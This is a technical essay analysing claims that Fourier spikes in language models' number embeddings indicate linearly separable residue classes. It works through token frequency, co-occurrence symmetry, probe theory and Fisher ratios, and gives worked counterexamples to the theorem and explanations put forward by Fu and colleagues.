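| | Ending in 0 | Ending in 5 | Each other number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 19 | 50 | 25 | 12 |
| 20 to 29 | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Average | 40 | 20 | 10 |

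With each count treated as a one-coordinate embedding, N = 20. The power is 80 at frequencies 1/10 and 5/10 (periods 10 and 2) and 320 at frequency 2/10 (period 5). At the non-harmonic frequencies, it is between 20 and 69. The counts therefore have spikes at all three periods even though no model is involved.

The period-5 spike doesn't require numbers ending in 5 to be especially frequent. If their counts fell to the level of the other digits, every harmonic would have power 180, because a single bump every ten numbers spreads its power equally over all nine harmonics. Number frequencies could therefore produce the spike even though Woodin and colleagues found little effect of being a multiple of five. In their model of the frequencies of all numbers up to a million, being a multiple of ten raised the expected count about twelvefold, with size and other kinds of roundness held fixed. Being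 a multiple of five on its own raised it by about 6%, with an interval that included zero effect.

The relevant counts for a language model are those of the tokens in its training text, which differ from the counts of numbers. Each mention of a year in the 1990s adds a 199 to the Llama-3 token counts, so 199 is far more common as a token than as a number. Fu and colleagues counted the tokens in their training text and found the spikes at 2, 5 and 10 there too. They ran the usual probe on these counts, with a single coordinate per number, and its accuracy stayed at chance for every modulus.

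### How counts enter an embedding

A language model has to learn how common each token is in order to predict text well. It scores each token i by the dot product of its embedding e_i with the final vector h, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(e_i\cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j\cdot h)}.$$

Training lowers the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next. The gradient of this loss with respect to e_i is the average of (p_i − y_i)h, where y_i is 1 if token i comes next and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that h has some component with the same nonzero value c in every context. Along that direction, the gradient is c times the difference between the average predicted probability of token i and its actual frequency. It vanishes only when the two agree, so training pushes e_i along this direction until the model reproduces the token's base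 rate. (When input and output share one table, e_i also receives gradients from its use as an input, so the match need not be exact.)

GPT-2 has such a component. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) examined a bias vector that GPT-2 adds to every final vector, whatever the context. The bias vector's dot product with a word's embedding correlates well with how common the word is.

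Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, derived an approximate formula that needs no bias vector. The logarithm of token i's average probability is roughly e_i · h̄ plus a constant, where h̄ is the average of h over many contexts. In GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, which both use one table for input and output, a linear function of the embedding accounts for 89% of the variance in log probability. The researchers then moved individual embeddings along the fitted direction. In GPT-2, this changed the tokens' average probabilities by close to the intended factors and had little effect on other tokens, which is good evidence that the model uses this direction to set base rates.

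The formula puts a floor under the spikes. If e(n) · h̄ equals the log frequency of n plus a constant, then taking the transform of both sides gives h̄ · F_ν = L_ν at every nonzero frequency, where L_ν is the transform of the log frequencies. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

$$\|F_\nu\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{|L_\nu|^2}{\|\bar h\|^2}.$$

The embeddings must have some power wherever the log frequencies do. This bound is only as accurate as the approximation it relies on, but it does not depend on the model having learned arithmetic, and it applies to any architecture with a softmax output, including the LSTM.

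### Unigram Replace

Fu and colleagues used the run with randomly drawn numbers, which they call Unigram Replace, to test whether token frequency is enough on its own. They drew each number token independently from the overall distribution of number tokens, so "Bake at 350 degrees for 45 minutes" might become "Bake at 2 degrees for 10 minutes". The words and the positions of the numbers do not change. Each number stays about as common as before, since a number that made up 1% of the number tokens is drawn 1% of the time. The replacement destroys any relation between a number and the words or other numbers around it.

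The Transformer trained on this text still has nearly the same spectrum as the original model, while the probe is at chance.

Both results make sense given what the altered text contains. *Probability Signature* (2025), a mathematical analysis of how embeddings change in training, relates a token's embedding to the distributions of the tokens that come before and after it. Under Unigram Replace, those distributions are the same for every number, apart from sampling noise, so the model can learn only where numbers occur in general and how common each one is.

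The experiment therefore shows that token frequencies are sufficient to produce the spikes in this Transformer, but not that they are the only source of the spikes in the original model. By the identity, similar harmonic power means only that the class means are spread out by a similar amount relative to the median noise, and the directions could be quite different. The original model's κ of 85.4 at T = 10 is evidence that its embeddings contain more than base rates.

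The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw counts, so Fu and colleagues suggest that its number embeddings capture little beyond token frequency. This similarity and the failed probe together make the suggestion plausible, but matching spectra alone can't establish it. A more direct test would be to remove from the LSTM's embeddings the direction that best predicts log frequency and see whether the spikes disappear.

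When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned both Transformers on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one trained on the original text learned markedly faster than the one trained on Unigram Replace data. They present this as a sign that separable classes help with arithmetic. However, the original model had also seen numbers in meaningful contexts throughout training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separable classes from that of other things it learned there.

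### Periodic geometry from co-occurrence

Token frequency is a less convincing source of the spikes in word2vec and PPMI, because both methods largely divide it out. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a different account of periodic structure that starts from co-occurrence. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j their separate frequencies. Word2vec approximately factorises the matrix

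$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

and the resulting embeddings are its leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

Their central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the co-occurrence of two words, divided by P_iP_j, depends only on the distance between them. For example, January and March are related in the same way as June and August. When the words form a closed cycle, each row of the matrix is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves, so the embeddings are made of waves too, and the lowest-frequency pair puts the twelve months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues found this circle in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a Transformer from Google.

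The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. The months still formed a circle in the correct order when the entries for all pairs of months were set to zero. Many other words are seasonal ("ski" occurs more with December than with August), and these are enough to determine a month's position. Something similar may explain why a Transformer that never saw two numbers in one segment still learned about last digits from the surrounding words.

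This theory explains a spike at period 10 only if we also assume that numbers ten apart are more strongly associated, or share more contexts, than numbers nine or eleven apart. Karkada and colleagues mention numbers, which form a line with two ends, but do not analyse them in their data. For historical years, which also form a line, they found that association falls off smoothly with distance. A smooth decline produces waves whose strength decreases steadily with frequency, with no spike at period 10.

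If text has that property, the theory predicts a spike and also that each period contributes a sine and a cosine in separate directions. The ten last-digit means can then spread over as many as nine dimensions. In the matrix form of the identity, token frequency contributes a multiple of the same vector to every F_ν, so on its own it would place all ten means on a line. Both arrangements can have the same Φ_10.

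Token frequency therefore explains why spikes occur in nearly every system, including one trained on randomised numbers, while co-occurrence explains how periodic structure can extend beyond a single direction and why it can arise in methods that discount frequency.

They also predict different results for Unigram Replace. In that text, every number has the same association with every word, so given enough data, the rows of M for different numbers would be identical and the spikes should vanish from a PPMI table. With limited data, some trace of frequency would remain, because a rare number never occurs near most words, so its row has more zeros. Fu and colleagues report Unigram Replace only for the Transformer. Building a PPMI table from the same text would take no neural network training and would show how much of the spikes in word-count methods comes from frequency.

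## Why a spike does not guarantee separable classes

Token frequency and co-occurrence both push class means apart, and harmonic power measures only how far apart the class means are. A probe has a harder task, because it has to give the right answer for each number separately. The inference from a spike to separable classes skips over this difference. Written out as premises, it runs as follows:

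1. The embeddings have a Fourier spike at period T.
2. If the embeddings have a spike at period T, the residue classes mod T have different average embeddings.
3. If the class averages differ, a linear probe can tell the classes apart.
4. Therefore, the residue classes mod T are separable.

Premise 2 follows from the identity Φ_T = N · Tr(S_B), because power at the harmonic frequencies is nonzero only if the class means differ. Premise 3 holds for numbers on a circle, where every member of a class equals the class mean. In trained embeddings, the members scatter around the mean, and premise 3 includes no measure of that scatter.

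Fu and colleagues address the inference with a two-part theorem. Under part (i), embeddings without harmonic power (Φ_T = 0) have S_B = 0, and every linear probe for n mod T is at chance. Part (ii) contradicts premise 3. For any number of classes T, any power C, however large, and any margin ε > 0, however small, there are embeddings whose harmonic power exceeds C but on which no linear T-class classifier has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

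Part (ii) is correct, though the embeddings used to prove it have hardly any visible spike. Part (i) holds for the probes that Fu and colleagues fitted, at least on the numbers used for fitting, but not for linear classifiers in general.

### Probes when the class means coincide

The first half of part (i) is immediate. If Φ_T is zero, the identity makes Tr(S_B) zero too, so all the class means coincide. Fu and colleagues then conclude that no linear probe can beat chance, because the classes share the same mean. Six numbers with one coordinate each are enough to show that this doesn't follow:

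| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e(n) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The even numbers are at −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers are at 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, so Φ_2 = 0. But a threshold at 0 that labels negative values even and positive values odd gets four of the six right, or 67%, where chance is 50%.

Logistic regression would not find this threshold. Let the probe's score for "odd" be wx, where x is the embedding and w is the weight. Raising w slightly from zero lowers the loss on the four numbers at ±1 and raises it on the two at ±2. The loss changes twice as fast for each number at ±2 because it is twice as far from zero, so the average loss has zero slope at w = 0. The average loss is 0.693 at w = 0, 0.696 at w = 0.1 and 0.918 at w = 1. Because logistic loss is convex (bowl-shaped), its minimum is at w = 0, where the fitted probe gives every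 number a 50% chance of being odd.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), which develops a method for erasing a concept from embeddings, proves the general result that if all class means coincide, no linear probe can have a lower convex loss than the best constant probe. By Jensen's inequality, a probe's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average scores. Because the probe is linear, its average scores are its scores at the class mean. When the means coincide, these scores are the same for every class, so a probe that always gave them, whatever the input, would do at least as well. For logistic regression on T equally frequent classes, the best constant probe gives each class a probability of 1/T.

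They also proved the converse for the logistic loss: if no linear probe improves on the best constant, the class means must coincide. So whenever Φ_T is above zero, as it is at a spike, some linear probe has a lower loss than a constant on the numbers used to fit it. Premise 3 requires more than this, because a lower loss doesn't always bring higher accuracy. If the four numbers at ±1 in the example move in to ±0.9, the even mean becomes slightly positive and the odd mean slightly negative. Φ_2 is now above zero, and logistic regression fits a probe that calls positive numbers even, which misclassifies four of the six numbers.

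*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows that for any convex loss, there are data that one threshold classifies with as few errors as desired, while the linear classifier with the lowest loss is wrong almost every time. The six numbers are a rescaled case of this construction in which the class means are equal. A larger case has 495 even numbers at −1 and 5 at 99, and 495 odd numbers at 1 and 5 at −99. The class means are again equal and Φ_2 = 0, but a threshold at 0 classifies 990 of the 1,000 numbers correctly.

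These examples rely on a few distant points, but a plain circle also contradicts part (i). On the circle with period 10, all the power is at frequencies 1/10 and 9/10. The even and odd means both lie at the centre, and Φ_2 = 0. A straight line through the centre can separate the last digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Labelling the first group even and the second odd is correct for numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 9, which make up 60% of all numbers.

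The abstract of *LEACE* contains a similar overstatement, that the method "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept". Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe lowers a convex loss and that every linear score has the same average in each class. In the six-number example, the score x averages zero in both classes, yet the threshold classifies two-thirds of the even numbers as even and only one-third of the odd numbers as even. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can also still be informative about ranking when the class means are equal. In the example, a randomly chosen odd number has a higher x than a randomly chosen even number with probability 4/9, while an uninformative score would give 1/2.

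A researcher can also recover a property indirectly when the class means coincide. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, placed one cluster in each quadrant of a plane and gave opposite quadrants the same label. No fitted two-class linear probe can detect the label, but a four-class linear classifier can identify the quadrant, which determines the label. Similarly, for residue classes on the circle with period 10, a fitted parity probe outputs a constant, but a ten-class probe identifies the last digit perfectly, and therefore the parity.

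Part (i) does hold for perfect classification. If a linear classifier labels every number correctly, then every member of class c scores highest for c. Averaging over the class preserves this, so the classifier also assigns the mean of class c to c. The T class means therefore get T different labels, so they must be distinct, which means that perfectly separable classes always have some harmonic power.

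The guarantee for fitted probes applies only to the numbers used for fitting, and He and colleagues note the same limit for erasure methods. Fu and colleagues score their probes on held-out numbers, where the result can be worse than chance. Suppose the odd and even means coincide over all 1,000 numbers, and the researcher holds out 50 odd and 50 even numbers. If the held-out even numbers average slightly above the common mean in some direction, the remaining even numbers must average slightly below it. Any difference between the class means in the training set is therefore reversed in the test set, so a probe that relies on it will tend to be wrong. This could produce a negative κ, as could the similarity between neighbouring numbers.

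### The interleaving construction

To prove part (ii), Fu and colleagues give each number a single coordinate. Write n = mT + r, where r is the remainder and m is the number of complete blocks of T below n. For T = 10, r is the last digit and m is the rest of the number, so 27 has r = 7 and m = 2. The embedding is

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor = Ar + Bm,$$

where A and B are positive numbers. There are K = N/T blocks, and every class has one member in each of them. The mean of class r is therefore Ar + B(K − 1)/2. The second term is the same for all classes, so B has no effect on the distances between the means. Within a class, only m varies, so A has no effect on the spread. With one coordinate, the scatter matrices are single numbers:

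$$S_B = \frac{A^2(T^2-1)}{12}, \qquad S_W = \frac{B^2(K^2-1)}{12}, \qquad \Phi_T = \frac{N A^2 (T^2-1)}{12}.$$

For T = 10, N = 1,000 and A = 5, Φ_T is 206,250 for any value of B. At B = 0.03, each class spans less than 3 units and the classes start 5 units apart, so the ten classes don't overlap and a linear classifier can classify every number correctly. S_B/S_W is 275 at B = 0.03 but only about 0.0001 at B = 46.

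B is 46 because the proof requires it to exceed (T − 1)A, which is 45. Each block then ends before the next one starts, so the numbers lie along the line in their ordinary order and their last digits cycle from 0 to 9.

With this arrangement, a linear classifier can divide the numbers into at most T consecutive runs, each with one label. On a single axis, each class's score is a straight line, and the classifier picks the class whose line is highest at the given point. The maximum of these lines is a convex curve, so its slope never decreases, and each class can have the highest score on at most one stretch of the axis.

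A run of L consecutive numbers contains at most (L + T − 1)/T numbers with the same remainder. Adding this up over T runs whose lengths total N gives at most N/T + T − 1 correct answers, so

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac1T + \frac{T-1}{N}.$$

For T = 10 and N = 1,000, the limit is 109 correct answers, or 10.9%. Increasing N brings the limit as close to 1/T as desired, and increasing A and B together makes Φ_T as large as desired. This proves part (ii).

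The argument works only if A and B are ordinary numbers, so that the signal and the noise share one axis. On the project's web page, Fu and colleagues describe them as vectors whose contributions lie on "independent axes". Each number then has a coordinate Ar and a separate coordinate Bm. A probe can give the second coordinate zero weight and classify the last digit from the first, where the ten classes are at ten distinct points, so its accuracy is 100% at any B. Both versions have the same harmonic power and total noise, but a linear probe can ignore noise only when it lies in a different direction from the signal.

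### How much of a spike the construction has

Part (ii) is about Φ_T, which can be large without any peak relative to neighbouring frequencies. To see how much of a peak the construction has, rewrite the embedding as a steady climb plus a sawtooth:

$$e(n) = \frac{B}{T}\,n + \Big(A-\frac{B}{T}\Big)(n \bmod T).$$

The sawtooth repeats every T numbers, so it has power only at the harmonics. At every other nonzero frequency ν, the power comes from the climb alone and equals (B/T)² · N/(4 sin² πν). At a harmonic, the transforms of the climb and the sawtooth differ only in their coefficients, which add up to A, so the power is A² · N/(4 sin² πν). The sine barely changes between neighboring grid frequencies, so the power at a harmonic is about (AT/B)² times the power beside it.

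The proof requires B to exceed (T − 1)A, which keeps this ratio below (T/(T − 1))², or less than 1.24 for T = 10. At B = 46 the harmonic is only 18% higher than its neighbours. At B = 50 the embedding is 5n, a straight line with no period of ten, although Φ_10 is still 206,250. The proof therefore produces embeddings with large harmonic power but almost no spike, so nobody would have inferred separable classes from their spectra.

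The paper's illustration has a visible peak because it uses B = 31, where the ratio is 2.6. That value is below the proof's threshold of 45, so neighbouring blocks overlap and the ordering argument does not apply. The classes still interleave, but in a different repeating order, and counting them directly gives the same 10.9% limit.

The condition on B is stricter than necessary. With B = A = 5, the embedding is 5(r + m), and many numbers have the same embedding. For instance, 9, 18, 27, 36, 45, 54, 63, 72, 81 and 90 all have r + m = 9, so they share the embedding 45 despite having ten different last digits. A classifier must give all ten the same answer, so it can be right about only one. There are 109 distinct embeddings, and no two numbers with the same last digit share one, so the limit is again 109 correct answers. This limit applies to nonlinear classifiers too. The harmonics are now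 about 100 times as high as their neighbours.

| B (with A = 5) | S_B/S_W | Harmonic power relative to neighbours | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 275 | about 2.8 million | 100% |
| 5 | 0.0099 | 100 | at most 10.9% |
| 31 | 0.00026 | 2.6 | at most 10.9% |
| 46 | 0.00012 | 1.18 | at most 10.9% |

Dividing B = A by a whole number s makes the peak even taller, multiplying the ratio by s². It also multiplies the margin above chance in the accuracy limit by s, but a large enough N makes that margin as small as desired. The same formula for e(n) therefore proves a stronger version of part (ii), in which the visible spike is arbitrarily tall and accuracy is still close to chance.

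### Pooled evidence and single numbers

A spike can accompany poor classification in much less contrived embeddings. Suppose every even number has the value +1 and every odd number −1, with independent random noise of standard deviation 10 added to each. With N = 1,000, the signal contributes a power of 1,000 at frequency 1/2 and the noise contributes about 100 at every frequency, so the total at 1/2 is about 1,100, or 11 times the background. Random variation also raises the power at some other frequencies, but the highest of them would typically reach about seven times the background, so the spike stands out.

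The best way to classify a single number is by its sign. An even number has a positive value whenever its noise is above −1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation below zero. This happens about 54% of the time, and by symmetry odd numbers are classified correctly just as often. The resulting κ of 8 at T = 2 is close to the LSTM's 9, but this doesn't establish that the LSTM's embeddings are built this way.

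The spectrum and the classifier give such different results because the transform pools all N numbers. At frequency 1/2 it adds the even entries and subtracts the odd ones. The signal has the same sign in every term, so its total grows in proportion to N, while the random noise partly cancels and grows only as √N. In general, if the classes sit at ±δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

$$\frac{\text{power at } 1/2}{\text{background}} \approx 1 + N\,\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

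where Φ without a subscript is the cumulative normal distribution, not harmonic power. N appears only in the first formula. With a million numbers the spike would be about 10,000 times the background, and the best accuracy would still be 54%. In the same way, a survey of 500 people in each of two towns could establish that one town is taller on average, yet a person's height would be a poor guide to where they live.

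The same pooling affects real number embeddings, because the identity for Φ_T and its counterpart for the noise give an exact relation for any T that divides N:

$$\frac{\text{average power at the harmonics}}{\text{average power at other nonzero frequencies}} = \frac{N-T}{T-1}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)}{\mathrm{Tr}(S_W)}.$$

For N = 1,000 and T = 10, the first factor on the right is 110. If the nine harmonics average ten times the power of the other frequencies, Tr(S_B) is one-eleventh of Tr(S_W). Differences between last digits then account for a twelfth of the total variance in the embeddings, and the rest is variation among numbers that share a last digit. Whether the classes are separable depends on the directions of the variation.

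Fu and colleagues present the LSTM as evidence that the interleaving construction describes something that happens in practice. The LSTM resembles the construction only loosely. Part (ii) of the theorem limits the accuracy of every linear classifier on all N numbers, but the LSTM's embeddings have 1,024 coordinates for 1,000 numbers, so some linear classifier almost certainly gets the last digit of every number right. The probe fails because a classifier fitted to 900 of the numbers doesn't work on the other 100, and the theorem doesn't cover that kind of failure. The table of raw token counts matches the construction more closely, since it has a single coordinate, clear spikes and a probe at chance.

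### Separable classes without a visible spike

Conversely, classes can be separable even when the spike is weak. For example, each number could be represented by two coordinates. The first is +0.01 for even numbers and −0.01 for odd ones, with no noise. The second is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to parity. A threshold at 0 on the first coordinate classifies every number correctly, including those held out of training.

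The spectrum adds the power from both coordinates. With N = 1,000, the parity signal contributes 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 at frequency 1/2, and the noise contributes about 1 at every frequency. The noise power at a single frequency typically varies by about as much as its average, so an extra 0.1 is invisible. A visible spike is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for separable classes.

This example is consistent with the theorem, because Φ_2 is slightly above zero, as it must be when classes are perfectly separable. But it contradicts the abstract of Fu and colleagues, which describes "Fourier domain sparsity" as necessary for separability. Sparsity means that a few frequencies hold most of the power, and here the power is spread almost evenly over all of them. The theorem requires only that harmonic power not be exactly zero. Almost any set of trained embeddings meets this condition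 at every period, so part (i) rarely rules out separability in practice.

Remainders mod 3 may be a real example of classes that are separable without a prominent spike. A linear probe on Llama-3-8B's number embeddings has a κ of 99.8 at T = 3, but Fu and colleagues name only periods 2, 5 and 10 when they describe the spikes in released models. Comparing the power near frequency 1/3 with the power at surrounding frequencies would show whether that model also has a spike there. Such a spike would be spread over neighbouring grid points, which makes it easier to miss in a plot.

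## How within-class noise decides probe accuracy

When each number is represented by a single coordinate, a probe cannot separate the signal from the noise. With many coordinates, it can use a direction along which the classes differ a lot and the members of each class differ little. Its accuracy depends on how well the best directions separate the classes.

### The Fisher ratio

A linear score v · e(n) reduces each embedding to one number. Over all N numbers, the variance of this score has two parts: v^⊤S_B v comes from differences between the class means, and v^⊤S_W v comes from scatter within the classes. Their ratio is

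$$J(v) = \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}.$$

The Fisher ratio is the largest value of J over all directions. At the maximum, the gradient of J is zero, which gives S_B v = J(v) S_W v. The maximizing v is therefore an eigenvector of S_W⁻¹S_B, and the Fisher ratio is that matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B). Unlike Φ_T, the Fisher ratio doesn't depend on the overall scale of the embeddings.

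With two equally large classes whose means lie at +δ and −δ from the centre, S_B = δδ^⊤. The best direction is then S_W⁻¹δ, and the Fisher ratio is δ^⊤S_W⁻¹δ. If the noise is Gaussian and has the same covariance in both classes, the highest possible accuracy is

$$\text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\delta^\top S_W^{-1}\delta}\right),$$

where Φ without a subscript is again the cumulative normal distribution. In one dimension this reduces to the earlier formula Φ(δ/σ).

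If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the best probe direction runs straight from one class mean to the other. Otherwise it tilts away from the noisier directions, which loses some signal but removes proportionally more noise.

### Noise that a second coordinate cancels

The earlier example had a parity signal of ±1 in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. Adding a second coordinate with equally strong noise but no signal leaves the best accuracy at 54% if the two noises are independent.

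Now suppose the two noises have a correlation of 0.999. The second coordinate still contains no information about parity, but it is an almost exact copy of the noise on the first. Subtracting 0.999 times the second coordinate from the first keeps the whole signal and reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 10 to 0.45. The signal is now 2.24 standard deviations from zero, and the best accuracy is 98.7%. For a correlation of ρ,

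$$S_W = 100\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta^\top S_W^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{100\,(1-\rho^2)}.$$

In this example, a linear probe can classify almost every point correctly, even though the gap between the class means is 2 and each class has a standard deviation of 10 on both coordinates. This is a counterexample to the claim Fu and colleagues make on their project page that no linear probe can beat chance if the within-class clouds "dwarf the gap between means".

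The eigenvalues of S_W are the noise variances along the principal axes of the cloud. The condition number, cond(S_W), is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. With independent noise, the cloud is round, its variance is 100 in every direction, and the condition number is 1. With a correlation of 0.999, the cloud is long and thin, with a variance of 199.9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.1 along the diagonal (1, −1), so the condition number is 1,999. In these two cases, the probe is far more accurate with the badly conditioned noise, because part of the signal lies along the low-variance diagonal.

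Turning the signal to point along one of the diagonals, without changing its length, gives two more cases.

| Direction of the signal | Correlation of the noise | cond(S_W) | Fisher ratio | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 54.0% |
| First coordinate | 0.999 | 1,999 | 5.0 | 98.7% |
| Diagonal (1, 1) | 0.999 | 1,999 | 0.005 | 52.8% |
| Diagonal (1, −1) | 0.999 | 1,999 | 10 | 99.9% |

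All four cases have the same total signal (Tr(S_B) = 1) and the same total noise (Tr(S_W) = 200), so their expected power spectra are identical. The last three also have the same condition number and differ only in how much of the noise lies along the signal, yet their accuracy ranges from barely above chance to nearly perfect.

A small amount of noise in the wrong place can undo the cancellation. In the second case, adding independent noise with a variance of 4 to the first coordinate raises total noise by 2% and lowers the condition number from 1,999 to 97, but the best accuracy drops from 98.7% to 69%. The new noise moves a number in the same direction as a change of parity would, and it can't be subtracted because the second coordinate has no copy of it.

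In general, let J₀ be the Fisher ratio for two classes before the extra noise, and let the extra noise have covariance εδδ^⊤. The new ratio is

$$J = \frac{J_0}{1+\varepsilon J_0} < \frac1\varepsilon.$$

*Information-limiting correlations* (Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues, 2014) describes this limit in neuroscience, where the coordinates are neurons' responses and the two classes are similar stimuli. Recording more neurons can raise J₀ without limit, but J never exceeds 1/ε. Similarly, noise that shifts a number embedding in the same direction as a change of remainder can limit a probe even when the embedding has 1,024 coordinates.

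*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) uses the overlap of signal and noise to analyse a simpler classifier that assigns each item to the nearest class average. That classifier always uses the direction between the class averages, so it can't cancel noise, and its accuracy would be 54% in both of the first two cases in the table. A linear probe can use other directions, so its accuracy depends on the noise that remains after any cancellation.

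### Bounds from harmonic power

Fu and colleagues prove that harmonic power bounds the Fisher ratio J from above and below. For a unit vector v, the numerator of J is at most λ_max(S_B), the largest eigenvalue of S_B, which can't exceed the sum of all the eigenvalues, Tr(S_B) = Φ_T/N. The denominator is at least λ_min(S_W), the smallest eigenvalue of S_W. J is therefore at most Φ_T/(N λ_min(S_W)).

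For the lower bound, they evaluate J along the eigenvector of S_B with the largest eigenvalue. The T class offsets sum to zero, so S_B has at most T − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, and the largest is at least their average, Φ_T/(N(T − 1)). The noise in that direction is at most λ_max(S_W). The best direction does at least as well as this one. With J* standing for the Fisher ratio, the two bounds are

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\cdot\frac{\Phi_T/N}{\lambda_{\max}(S_W)} \;\le\; J^{*} \;\le\; \frac{\Phi_T/N}{\lambda_{\min}(S_W)}.$$

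The upper bound is (T − 1) · cond(S_W) times the lower bound. In the two-coordinate example, Φ_2/N is 1. With independent noise, both bounds are 0.01, so the Fisher ratio must be 0.01. With correlated noise, the bounds are 0.005 and 10, and the two diagonal signals attain them.

Fu and colleagues write the lower bound with cond(S_W) · λ_min(S_W) in place of λ_max(S_W), and conclude that a large condition number "drastically lowers the minimum bound". That is true if the smallest noise variance stays fixed. If the largest stays fixed instead, a larger condition number means some directions have less noise, which raises the upper bound and leaves the lower bound unchanged. A large condition number therefore means that the signal's direction matters a great deal, but it doesn't determine whether that direction is noisy.

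Calling the best direction an "absolute ceiling" on a probe's performance needs a qualification, because the means of ten classes can differ along nine directions and a probe can combine them. If the best direction has a Fisher ratio of 0.29, the noise is Gaussian, and the ten means are evenly spaced on a line, the best accuracy is about 17%. If every mean is instead equally far from every other, all nine directions have a ratio of 0.29 and the best accuracy is about 58%. A high Fisher ratio can also accompany poor accuracy. If nine classes share one mean and the tenth is far away, the ratio is very large, but a probe can only identify the tenth class and guess among the rest, so its accuracy is 20%.

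### The measured scatter

Fu and colleagues give the harmonic power, Fisher ratio and condition number for T = 10 beside several of their spectra. They give no condition number for the raw token counts, but it must be 1 because each number has a single coordinate.

| System | Φ_10 | Fisher ratio | cond(S_W) | κ at T = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Muon) | 33.8 | 23.3 | 122 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (Muon) | 24.6 | 20.0 | 126 | 78 |
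| LSTM, 12 layers | 337.4 | 0.290 | 8,569 | 2 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 736.3 | 0.698 | 20,297 | 2 |
| Token counts | 94.0 | 0.046 | 1 | 3 |

The 12-layer LSTM has more harmonic power than the Transformer, but its Fisher ratio is eighty times smaller. In the Transformer's best direction, the variance between last-digit classes is 23 times the variance within them. In the LSTM, the variance within classes is at least 3.4 times the variance between them in every direction.

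Fu and colleagues say that the difference between the two models "lies in the condition number", because the LSTM's noise is very unequal across directions and so buries the periodic signal. But unequal noise doesn't necessarily bury the signal, as the correlated-noise example shows, and their own measurements also count against this explanation. The probe fails on the token counts and on the one-coordinate embeddings in their interleaving proof, though both have the lowest possible condition number. The 4-layer LSTM has more than twice the condition number of the 12-layer LSTM, but its Fisher ratio is also higher, by about the same factor as its harmonic power.

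In their more careful theoretical discussion, they write that the signal disappears if it "aligns with the dimensions of maximum within-class noise". They could check this for the LSTM by comparing the noise variance along the main signal direction with the average over all directions, but they don't report that comparison. The low Fisher ratio is indirect evidence of overlap, since it means no direction has much signal relative to its noise.

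The best evidence for Fu and colleagues' account is the run in which they added residual connections to the 12-layer LSTM. The condition number fell from 8,569 to 1,048. For parity (T = 2), κ rose from 9 to 85, which corresponds to 92.5% probe accuracy. For the last digit (T = 10), it rose from 2 to 39, which corresponds to 45% accuracy.

The condition number and the probe scores changed together, but one may not have caused the other. Adding residual connections changes how the whole network trains, so better training could explain both changes. The new condition number is still more than eight times the Transformer's, but κ at T = 2 is only 11 points lower. If the condition number itself determined probe accuracy, such a large difference should have lowered κ more.

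### A noise matrix without an inverse

The definition of the Fisher ratio assumes that S_W is invertible, but for the full embeddings it is not. The 1,000 deviations ε_n sum to zero within each of the ten classes, so they span at most 990 of the embedding's 1,024 dimensions. The within-class variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 34 directions, which makes the condition number infinite.

The Fisher ratio would normally be infinite as well. If the 1,000 embeddings are linearly independent, some direction v gives numbers the same score when they share a last digit and different scores when they don't, so the within-class variance along v is zero. As with perfect accuracy on the training numbers, this would hold under any labelling, so an infinite ratio would not be evidence of last-digit structure.

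Fu and colleagues note that S_W is invertible only if d is at most N − T or after a projection to at most N − T dimensions. They don't state which projection they used or how many dimensions they kept. Their values are finite, so they must have either reduced the dimension or smoothed S_W in some way.

The number of dimensions kept matters because the Fisher ratio rises with it even when the embeddings are unrelated to the labels. For 1,000 random Gaussian vectors in ten classes, the expected ratio is about 0.18 in 100 dimensions, 0.28 in 160, 1.4 in 500 and 17 in 900. The LSTM's ratio of 0.290 is what chance would produce in about 160 dimensions. It is no evidence of last-digit structure if Fu and colleagues kept that many, but considerable evidence if they kept only 20.

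This could also explain why the 4-layer LSTM has a higher Fisher ratio but no better probe score. Fu and colleagues calculate the ratio from all the numbers at once, so it can include differences between the class means that don't generalize to held-out numbers.

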